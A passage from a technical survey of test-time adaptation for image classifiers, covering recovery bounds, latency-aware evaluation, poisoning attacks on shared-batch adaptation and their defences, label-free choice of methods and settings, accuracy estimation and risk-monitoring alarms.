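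Resetting a model on a fixed schedule can interrupt one that is working well or leave a collapsed one in use until the next reset. Each full reset also discards everything the model has learned about conditions that may return. To avoid these problems, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) resets only parts of the network, and only when the risk of collapse seems high. It also adds a penalty that helps recover useful knowledge after a reset.

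### How quickly a model can recover after a shift

Every reset or change of conditions starts a period of poor accuracy. Zhou and colleagues define the recovery complexity $\tau$ as the number of batches until the model's excess error stays below a target $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They measure excess error relative to whichever model near the original weights has the lowest label-free loss, so a model can recover fully in this sense and still make many mistakes.

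Their analysis assumes that the gradients of the label-free loss $\psi$ and the true loss $\ell$ satisfy

$$\nabla\psi^\top\nabla\ell \;\ge\; \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is the strength of the alignment and $\zeta \ge 0$ allows for some bias. It also makes the following assumptions:

- The label-free loss is strongly convex near the original weights, both losses are smooth, and the gradients have limited size and noise.
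- The weights never leave this neighbourhood.
- The distribution stays constant after the shift, and dependence between images fades geometrically.

If there is no bias, any method that sees only noisy gradients of the label-free loss needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}$$

batches, where $B/C$ is the effective batch size. Ordinary gradient descent with a well-chosen step size matches this up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the size of the shift, provided that $\zeta$ is small and noise dominates each batch's gradient. Halving the alignment quadruples the recovery time, and a stream with $C = 5$ takes five times as long as one with independent images. In a simulation with one weight and batches of 16, recovery took 19 batches at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 77 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

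For a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ shifts, the share of time that the error exceeds the target is at most

$$\delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

With $\tau = 50$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 10% for nine shifts and 55% for 99 shifts. When the data shift gradually, the target must also be loose enough to cover the error from treating the stream as a series of constant stretches.

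The assumptions exclude much of what goes wrong in practice. A collapsing model does not stay near its original weights, and entropy is not convex near a 50/50 prediction, where it peaks. The bounds therefore describe how fast a stable method can recover, but they do not show that Tent is stable. Alignment separates success from failure in the table of class runs above, but it is less reliable across datasets. CIFAR-10-C had the weakest average alignment of three benchmarks, at 0.066, but the largest gain from Tent, at 23 points.

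### Charging methods for the time they take

Recovery in 50 batches is of little use if the system misses half of them while it computes updates. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, score methods under three kinds of time limit:

- **Hard deadlines:** batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses those it cannot process in time. The score is the share of batches processed times the accuracy on them.
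- **Waiting users:** every batch gets a prediction, but a late one counts for less. If $\lambda$ is the normal prediction time and $d$ the extra delay, the accuracy is multiplied by $1/(1 + d/(T-\lambda))$, so it counts for half when the total wait reaches $T$.
- **A fixed budget:** the model adapts until it has used a set amount of extra time, then stays frozen.

The tests used ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 64. With Tent, users waited about 97 milliseconds per batch instead of 40. With $T$ at 50 milliseconds, this delay multiplies Tent's accuracy by 0.15, reducing it from 42.9% to 6.5%. The table shows the strictest version of each limit. ETA is EATA without the Fisher penalty, and CMF is another gradient-based method.

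| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy without limits (%) | Hard deadlines | Waiting users | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
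| DeYO | 129.7 | 48.8 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

SAR is the slowest method here because it searches for flat minima. Under a fixed one-second budget, most gradient-based methods reached only 0.1% accuracy for a different reason. They used up the budget within about 20 batches, and the frozen models then relied on running statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT-IM avoided this by keeping the source statistics. An operator who plans to stop adapting should therefore check which statistics the frozen model will use.

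Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit. ETA came first in 103, mostly under moderate limits. LAME did worse than no adaptation in all 240, but Sreeram and colleagues used well-mixed classes, which do not suit it. They also reset every method between corruptions, so they tested the effect of adaptation's computing time, not its stability over long streams. When batches arrived at a quarter of the maximum rate, the ranking of methods was almost the same as without time limits.

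## When an attacker controls part of the data

A frozen model classifies each input on its own, so a malicious input can affect only its own answer. But if a service adapts the model by recomputing statistics or updating weights on batches that mix inputs from many users, each user's inputs influence the answers others receive.

### Influence through a shared batch

An attacker can affect how the model processes other images most directly through batch normalization, when its statistics come from the current batch. Suppose a batch has 200 images, and one channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the honest images. One honest image has an activation of 0.2, and positive values count as evidence of a stop sign in the next layer. If an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 images, each with an activation of 6, the batch mean rises to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.63. The honest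 activation becomes (0.2 − 0.3)/1.63 = −0.06, so its sign changes even though the image and the network's weights are unaltered.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how far this influence extends. Their attacker tries to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one chosen image that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but cannot change those images or the training data. In the main experiments, the attacker's own images could have any pixel values, so they might look abnormal.

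The table shows how often this succeeded (%) in batches of 200 at medium severity. Each range covers six adaptation methods, including recomputed statistics, Tent and several kinds of pseudo-labels. A dash marks combinations outside the main comparison.

| Test set | 2.5% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23–26 | 46–55 | 83–93 |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26–47 | 72–94 | 100 |
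| ImageNet-C | 58–81 | 93–99 | 100 | – |

Ten malicious images were enough for an attack to succeed on ImageNet-C, but usually not on CIFAR-10-C. The number of classes probably matters, since the same architecture was easier to attack with 100 classes than with 10.

Recomputing the statistics without updating any weights was at least as vulnerable as the other five methods in every case, so the attack can work through the shared statistics alone. Weight updates give the attacker a second route and can carry the damage into later batches. Methods that correct each image separately, such as MEMO with its resets or DDA, avoid both routes.

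The attacker can also raise the error rate on honest images in general. When 10% of the images were malicious, the error rate with recomputed statistics on honest ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. A less noticeable version of the attack on CIFAR-10-C still succeeded on its chosen image more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on other honest images fell by only about 2 points. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to malicious images to an almost invisible level, 32 such images in a batch of 200 achieved nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

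### What the attacker can know and control

Few attackers can read a service's current weights and its other users' images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs neither, because the attacker prepares the malicious images on a substitute model. The paper found test-time training, Tent and two other methods generally vulnerable. But the attacker submitted all the malicious images before any honest user arrived, which is also unusual.

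Su, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) that such assumptions exaggerate the risk. Their attacker knows the original model, which is often public, but not its adapted weights, and never sees other users' images. The attacker's batches arrive between other users' batches during adaptation, so they do harm mainly by changing the model's weights rather than through shared batch statistics.

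The table shows the error (%) on benign CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity. The second column of results is for the attack by Wu and colleagues, adjusted to these rules. The last two are for attacks by Su and colleagues, one using images that leave the model uncertain and the other using images that it confidently misclassifies.

| Method | No attack | Earlier attack, adjusted | Uncertain images | Confident errors |
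|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

The earlier attack loses most of its effect under these rules. The new attacks seriously harm Tent and EATA but hardly affect CoTTA and ROID, which average the model's weights over time or with the source weights. Even under attack, SAR, CoTTA and ROID have much lower error than the frozen model, whose error is 43.8% with or without an attack. On ImageNet-C, even Tent has a lower error under the strongest attack (78.0%) than the frozen model (82.1%). CoTTA is less robust on that dataset, where one standard attack raises its error from 62.5% to 72.4% when the malicious batches arrive close together.

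These tests restrict what the attacker knows but give it a lot of freedom otherwise. Half of the data were malicious, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, about ten times the limit in the earlier study, where the changes were nearly invisible.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, assume the attacker knows only the original model, not the adaptation method, but has some images in the same batch as the victims'. The attack changes the model's answer only for images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch stuck on an object. Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark, it succeeded in 79% to 96% of cases on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, the mark produced the attacker's label in less than 4% of cases.

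This attack is also hard to notice, even if an operator without labels watches for a sudden rise in one predicted class. On CIFAR-10-C, the distribution of predicted classes stayed close to the distribution without an attack, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack that affected whole classes.

The contrast with the results of Su and colleagues suggests that sharing a batch matters at least as much to an attacker as knowing the weights. An operator could therefore adapt to each user's data separately, although the smaller batches would give noisier statistics.

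An attacker can also affect other users through a federated system, in which many devices adapt their own copies of a model and a server combines the updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that an attack without access to the current weights or other users' data was weaker than one with full access, but still effective. Both attacks were stronger when the server combined updates more often.

An attacker may not need a model or altered images. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, show that repeatedly submitting genuine images that a continually adapting model has misclassified can make it collapse. Many methods train on randomly altered copies of each image. If the model's label is wrong, the copies add more wrong examples around the mistake, and the region that the model assigns to the wrong class expands. In a simulation with two classes, the model collapsed only when it both received repeated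 errors and trained on altered copies. Without the copies, repeated errors only moved the boundary between the classes. An ordinary user who keeps retrying a failed image could cause the same problem by accident.

### Defences and their costs

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the batch mean with the median:

$$\eta = \mathrm{median}(z_i), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\eta)^2$$

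where the $z_i$ are a channel's $n$ activations over all images and positions. The layer then subtracts $\eta$ and divides by $\rho$. A single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, whereas the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as these are the majority. In the example with 10 malicious images, the median moves from 0 to only about 0.07 if the honest activations follow a normal distribution. The honest activation of 0.2 therefore stays positive.

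The table gives results for recomputed statistics at the highest severity, with batches of 200. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the model, the batch and the defence.

| Test set | Malicious share | Attack success, mean (%) | Attack success, median (%) | Error without attack, mean (%) | Error without attack, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
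| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 91.8 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 97.8 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

Using the median lowers accuracy only slightly on the CIFAR sets and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. Park and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a median in the formula for $\rho^2$, which defended strongly against the attack but reduced accuracy substantially. Protection weakens as the attacker controls more of the data, and with 40% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C the attack succeeded 38% of the time.

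The 2026 attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the median's derivative is zero for every value except the middle one, so differentiating through it gives an attacker almost no guidance. They instead prepared their images on the original network, using means, and the images remained effective after the switch to medians. Part of the median's apparent protection may therefore come only from the difficulty of computing an attack.

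Another defence gives the stored source statistics more weight, since an attacker cannot change them. In the earlier example, giving a stored mean of 0 a weight of 60% reduces the attacker's shift from 0.3 to 0.12, too little to change the sign of 0.2. The same weight leaves 60% of any genuine shift in the mean uncorrected. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, however, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell only when the weight exceeded 60%. Using this weight in a network whose training had included adversarial images cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images among 200 from nearly 100% to about 20%.

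The attack distorted late layers most, so Wu and colleagues also tried using only source statistics there. This further reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy by about 2%. Burns and Steinhardt had found that the same choice helps when a batch has an uneven mix of classes, so it may protect against both problems.

Filtering by entropy takes little compute but is a weak defense. In the tests by Park and colleagues, 20% of each batch was malicious, and malicious images still made up at least 15% of what remained after filtering. Nguyen and Nguyen's images had even lower entropy than benign ones. A filter such as EATA's also acts too late to protect the batch statistics, because it decides which images may update the weights only after all of them have contributed to the batch mean. SAR's search for flat minima adds little protection, since the malicious images tended to produce small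 gradients.

Combining several precautions works better when the attack works by changing the model's weights. Su and colleagues added them one at a time to entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the error (%) under their two attacks.

| Defence | Uncertain images | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Entropy filter | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Filter and altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
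| Filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The last row is close to Tent's 19.7% without an attack. But the attack by Hoang and colleagues exploits altered copies, so a precaution against one attack can expose the model to another. Averaged weights also protect only partly. CoTTA reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it to about 41%.

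### Correcting adversarial images

Test-time correction can also defend against adversarial images, which contain small changes that an attacker has calculated to cause an error. A method that moves images back towards the training distribution might remove these changes.

Natural shifts such as noise and fog don't depend on the model, so the relevant measure is average error. An attacker instead looks for the worst change within a limit. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and every pixel can change by 0.03 in either direction. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by 0.01 × 0.03 × √10,000 = 0.03. If the attacker chooses every sign, the total can change by 0.01 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 3, which is a hundred times as much. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence that a model is safe against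 an attacker.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans adversarial images much as DDA cleans corrupted ones, by adding random noise and removing it with a diffusion model. If pixels range from −1 to 1 and the noisy image keeps 90% of the original's variance ($\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack limited to 8/255 of the pixel range changes each pixel by at most 0.06, so the noise largely covers it. More noise would cover a stronger attack but also destroy more of the object.

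The early results looked better than those of adversarial training, the standard defence. A proper test of such a defence needs an adaptive attacker, who knows about the purification and calculates changes that survive it. This is difficult because the noise differs on every run, so the attacker has to average over many runs, and because calculating a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, but with an approximate gradient. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found a practical way to attack through the whole process. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of purified classifiers by over 20 points more than earlier attacks did, and on ImageNet by over 10 points more.

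Other defences that adapt at test time have had similar setbacks. Croce and colleagues examined a range of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None was significantly better than a fixed, adversarially trained model, and some made the underlying model weaker while using more computation. When an attack fails because its gradients are poor, that is weak evidence that the defence would withstand a better attack, as the 2026 result against the median also suggests.

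R-TPT, which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, adapts CLIP's prompt to resist adversarial images. It starts from test-time prompt tuning (TPT), whose loss, the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over $B$ altered views, has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H(p_b) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first part is low when each view's prediction $p_b$ is confident, and the second is low when the views agree. On an adversarial image, the attack may still affect some views but not others, and forcing them to agree can pull the good predictions towards the wrong class. R-TPT therefore minimizes only the first part. It then combines the views' predictions, giving more weight to those that appear reliable.

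In the TTABC comparison of CLIP methods, Huang and colleagues found that R-TPT handled natural shifts about as well as TPT, with an average accuracy of 59.6%. On the corruptions of ImageNet-C, R-TPT reached only 4.54%, compared with 25.51% for unadapted CLIP. This gap may reflect a trade-off between resisting attackers and handling ordinary noise, but the comparison does not establish one, because none of its four kinds of shift involves adversarial images and BCA, which is not an adversarial defence, did just as badly on the same corruptions. Wu and colleagues did not find the same conflict with adversarial training in their experiments, where recomputing the statistics still improved the trained networks' accuracy on corrupted images. R-TPT's low score could come from its loss, its weighting of views or its settings. An operator whose cameras produce noisy images should test R-TPT on such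 images before using it as a defence.

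## Deciding whether to adapt without labels

An operator whose data have shifted can keep the frozen model or apply one of dozens of corrections, most of which have settings to choose, such as a step size. Keeping the frozen model is sometimes best. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on DomainNet-126, which contains pictures of 126 kinds of object in four styles. Even though they used all the test labels to choose the best settings for each method, only AdaContrast was more accurate than the frozen model, scoring 56.5% against 54.7%. The other six were less accurate.

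### Choosing settings without labels

Most papers list their final settings without explaining how they chose them, and some benchmarks choose them with the test labels. Cygert and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains without those labels. For each method that has settings, they tried at least eight combinations, with batches of ten images, and then picked one combination by each of several rules:

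- **Source accuracy:** the adapted model is the most accurate on labelled source images.
- **Another dataset:** the settings worked best on a different benchmark that has labels.
- **Consistency:** the model's predictions agree most closely on altered copies of the same image.
- **Entropy:** the predictions have the lowest entropy.

The table shows the resulting accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, where the frozen network scored 18.0%.

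| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Source accuracy | Another dataset | Consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 31.4 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| SAR | 31.3 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

EATA gains 18 points over the frozen network when its settings are chosen using test labels, but only 11 when they are chosen by source accuracy. With settings from another dataset, it does worse than no adaptation. EATA has more settings than Tent, so choosing them with test labels favours it over Tent. MEMO gains less, but it keeps most of its gain however its settings are chosen, probably because it resets after each image, so bad settings cannot do lasting damage.

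Entropy is a very poor guide for choosing the settings of methods that minimize it, because a collapsed model has the lowest entropy. Consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains on agreement between altered copies of the same input. It therefore helps to choose settings by a quantity that the method does not optimize. On a single pass through the data, settings chosen this way usually performed within a few points of the best ones.

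Even the better rules for choosing settings failed on longer streams. Over ten passes of CIFAR-100-C, Tent reached 60.4% accuracy with the best settings but 28.7% with settings from another dataset. Another rule scores how tightly images with similar predictions cluster. On a single pass, its choices matched the best settings for AdaContrast, but over ten passes of ImageNet-R they left AdaContrast with 7.4% accuracy.

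### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An estimate of each candidate model's accuracy would be enough to choose both the adaptation method and its settings. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy by running the adapted model several more times, with dropout randomly switching off parts of the network, and counting how often these runs disagree with the model's normal prediction.

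The rate at which the normal prediction and the dropout predictions disagree can estimate the error rate under two assumptions. The predictions must behave like independent draws from one family of models, and the family must be calibrated. Suppose that for a certain group of images, 80% of the draws are "dog" and 20% are "cat". Two draws then disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 32%. If the family is calibrated, 80% of these images are dogs and 20% are cats, so a draw also differs from the correct label 32% of the time.

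A collapsing model breaks the calibration assumption, since its draws all agree on the same wrong class. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by a penalty for skewed predictions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \left(\frac{E^{\mathrm{avg}}}{E^{\mathrm{max}}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement}$$

Here $E^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and $E^{\mathrm{max}}$ is its highest possible value. If the ratio is one half, the penalty is 8, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%. The same penalty would apply to an accurate model on a stream that actually contains mostly dogs, so the estimate is least trustworthy under label shift.

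On continual streams of the three standard corruption benchmarks, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.0, 5.7 and 9.2 points. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 15, 41 and 20 points. An error of 6 to 9 points is small enough that a collapse in accuracy would still be noticeable, but too large for choosing reliably between two methods that differ by 3 points.

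Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset a model. They reset it when the last five estimates fell below the five before them, or when the estimate dropped below a fixed limit. Averaged over six methods, resetting this way raised accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for resetting every time the corruption actually changed. Tent and EATA, which had collapsed, gained 37 and 49 points, but three stable methods, including SAR and RoTTA, each lost 5 to 6.

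A more precise estimate is possible if the operator has source data and a collection of models. Across many networks, source accuracy and target accuracy often lie on a straight line once the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, has rescaled both:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S) + b$$

The rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow the same line, and measuring it takes no labels. The operator can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement rates, then use them to convert each network's known source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = -0.2$, a source accuracy of 95% becomes 0.75 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.03, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 85%.

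For some shifts, unadapted networks do not follow a line. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation restores the line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, the line explained 33% of the variance in accuracy before adaptation with Tent and 97% after. The average error of the estimates fell from 13.5 to 2.3 points on Camelyon17 and from 5.9 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 6.0 to 4.6 on ImageNet-C.

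The explanation comes from a model with two classes whose features are normally distributed around $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta})$. If the shift only multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, the expression inside $\Phi$ is multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so plotting $\Phi^{-1}$ of target accuracy against $\Phi^{-1}$ of source accuracy puts all classifiers on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Recomputing the normalization statistics on noisy CIFAR-10 images brought real networks close to this condition. The cosine similarity between source and target class means rose from 0.69 to 0.99, and the predicted slope of 0.75 was close to the measured 0.76.

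The linear trend can be just as strong when adaptation leaves accuracy low, so it can be used to measure how well adaptation worked but does not guarantee a good result. The trend was weaker for networks without batch normalization and for T3A, which leaves the features misaligned. The method needs labelled source data, although 5% of the original amount worked nearly as well as all of it.

When models' target accuracy rises linearly with their source accuracy, the model with the highest source accuracy should also be the best on the target. Kim and colleagues used this to choose Tent's settings and came within 1.4 points of the best choice on Camelyon17, where choosing by entropy lost up to 48 points. But on ImageNet-C, models with very small step sizes did not fit the linear trend, and choosing the step size by source accuracy lost 9.7 points.

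### Alarms during use

An operator who has already chosen a method can also monitor it for signs of trouble. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, test for a change in the entropy of the predictions by placing imaginary bets. They first record the frozen model's entropies on held-out source images, which need no labels. Each new image $j$ then gets a rank $u_j$, the share of source images with a lower entropy. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and each image changes the total to

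$$S_j = S_{j-1}\,\big(1 + \epsilon_j\,(u_j - 0.5)\big)$$

where the stake $\epsilon_j$, between −2 and 2, depends only on earlier ranks. If the ranks are independent and evenly spread, no betting strategy can expect a profit, and the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the entropies have risen so that every rank is 0.8, a stake of 1 increases the money by 30% per image, and the total passes 20 after 12 images.

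Their method, POEM, also uses the stake to adapt the model. It computes a target rank, $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + (1-\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon)u$, and updates the normalization layers to move the image's entropy towards that rank. With a stake of 1, an image at the 80th percentile of the source entropies gets a target at the 72nd. On unshifted data the stake stays near zero, so the target stays close to the current rank and the model hardly changes. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, adapting one image at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA.

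The guarantee covers false alarms about entropy, which is only loosely related to accuracy. Bar and colleagues point out that label shift alone could trigger unnecessary adaptation. The test also uses only the average rank, so a shift that makes half the images easier and half harder could go undetected. Once POEM has restored the old entropies, the evidence of a shift stops growing even if many predictions are still wrong.

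Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for the error rate itself. It goes off at batch $t$ when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$$

where $U$ is an upper bound on the source error, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average target error so far, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. $L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The operator can therefore check after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

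Computing $L_t$ directly would take target labels. The label-free version flags a prediction when its uncertainty, one minus the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. For classification error, and leaving aside sampling error, the bound is then

$$\text{target error} \;\ge\; \text{share of target images flagged} \;-\; \text{share of source images flagged but correct}$$

If the model flags 45% of target images, and 8% of source images were flagged but classified correctly, the target error is at least 37%. With $U$ at 22% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once there is enough data to bring the sampling margin below 10 points.

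This bound holds only if the rate of false flags on the target is no higher than the rate of false flags on the source plus the rate of errors that the flags miss on the target. Suppose fog makes the model less confident, so that 30% of target images are flagged but correct, 15% are flagged and wrong, and 5% are wrong but unflagged. With 8% false flags on the source, the condition fails because 30% is more than 8% + 5%. The true error is 15% + 5% = 20%, well below the supposed minimum of 37%, so the alarm is false. Checking the condition requires labels, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge.

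In the experiments, the condition held almost everywhere for adapted models, partly because the threshold was recalculated on 1,000 labelled source images after each update. For every method tested, the alarm did not go off on clean images and went off within 25 batches on severe noise. It also detected a collapsed Tent model, although the flags were based on that model's own confidence. It failed for T3A until the distance to the nearest class prototype replaced uncertainty.

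Because $L_t$ bounds an average over the whole stream, a late failure takes time to show. If the error rate jumped to 60% after 1,000 batches at 20%, the average would take more than 200 further batches to rise above 27%. The guarantee also assumes that the data are independent, and neighbouring video frames are not.

### Situations that look the same but need different actions

A better estimator cannot help if the evidence does not show which action is best. Jhawar and Wang prove a limit that generalizes their keep-or-recentre example. Suppose two equally likely situations produce evidence with the same distribution, but adapting is best in the first and keeping the model unchanged is best in the second. A selector that uses only this evidence must choose "adapt" with the same probability $p$ in both. It is right with probability $p$ in the first and at most $1-p$ in the second, so on average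 it is wrong at least half the time.

Their example has only three possible inputs, which occur equally often in both situations.

| Input | Share of inputs | Frozen model predicts | Adapted model predicts | Probability of label 1, situation A | Probability of label 1, situation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| $x_2$ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.315 |
| $x_3$ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

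In situation A, the frozen model's error is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 56.25%, and the adapted model's is 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.325 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 25%. In situation B, the same calculation gives 21% for the frozen model and 52.75% for the adapted one. The wrong choice raises the error by more than 31 points in either situation, so any selector's error, averaged over the two situations, is at least 15.6 points above the better model's. Collecting more inputs does not help, because they reveal only the shares in the second column.

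At most one of the two situations can have the same label probabilities as the source data. An operator who could assume covariate shift and had enough source labels for these three inputs could therefore rule out the other situation. This is rarely possible with photographs, because they almost never repeat exactly.

If the evidence differs slightly between the situations, the limit weakens in proportion to the difference. The average probability of a wrong choice is at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, this probability is still at least 40%.

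Selectors often use less evidence than they could, because they summarize a set of images and ignore their order. Jhawar and Wang tested how much order matters with five actions: keeping the model, recomputing statistics, Tent, DeYO and ROID. They built pairs of streams from the same images, mixing the order in one and grouping similar classes together in the other. The best action differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126.

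They then trained selectors on simulated deployments, using labels to identify the best action for each, and tested them on corruptions or style changes excluded from training. They measured regret, the additional error compared with always taking the best action. On CIFAR-100-C, a selector that used detailed statistics that ignored order had a regret of 1.25 points. Adding information about how the frozen model's outputs changed along the stream reduced regret to 0.31 points. Always keeping the model unchanged had a regret of 4.98 points.

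MORPHEUS, which Danilowski and colleagues proposed in 2026, also chooses a method before any adaptation. It predicts each method's performance from the frozen model's entropy or from the geometry of its features. In Jhawar and Wang's tests, the feature version had a regret of 1.17 to 1.36 points, depending on how they computed the geometry, and the entropy version had 4.14. In the 82 CIFAR-100-C pairs with the clearest reversals, MORPHEUS never changed its choice because its inputs were the same for both orders. The selector that used order changed its choice in 93% of those pairs.

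These streams were designed to make order matter. On randomly generated streams, the selector that used order lost its advantage, with a regret of 0.34 points compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for the feature-based MORPHEUS. The DomainNet-126 result is also less impressive than it looks, because leaving the model unchanged was best for every stream that grouped similar classes together, and ROID was best for most mixed ones. A selector could therefore do well just by detecting whether the classes came in runs, and 11 numbers describing the stream were enough to reduce regret to 0.03 points.

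### Accept-or-keep certificates

A more cautious rule is to keep the frozen model unless there is proof that an update will improve it. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, compute an upper bound on the updated model's target error minus the original model's. The operator accepts the update only if the bound is below zero. The bound has three main parts:

- the difference in error on labelled source data, with a margin for sampling error
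- the effect of the change in inputs, estimated from unlabelled data
- an allowance for changes in the correct labels, which the operator must assume or check with target labels

A shift in the inputs can make an update much better on the target data than on the source data. Suppose there are two types of input, and the update raises the error by 96 points on one type and lowers it by 96 on the other. If the first type makes up 80% of the source data and 20% of the target data, the update is 57.6 points worse on the source and 57.6 points better on the target. In a simulation with these overall changes in error, the certificate accepted the update in all 1,000 runs. A version that used only the size of the shift, and not its direction, never accepted it.

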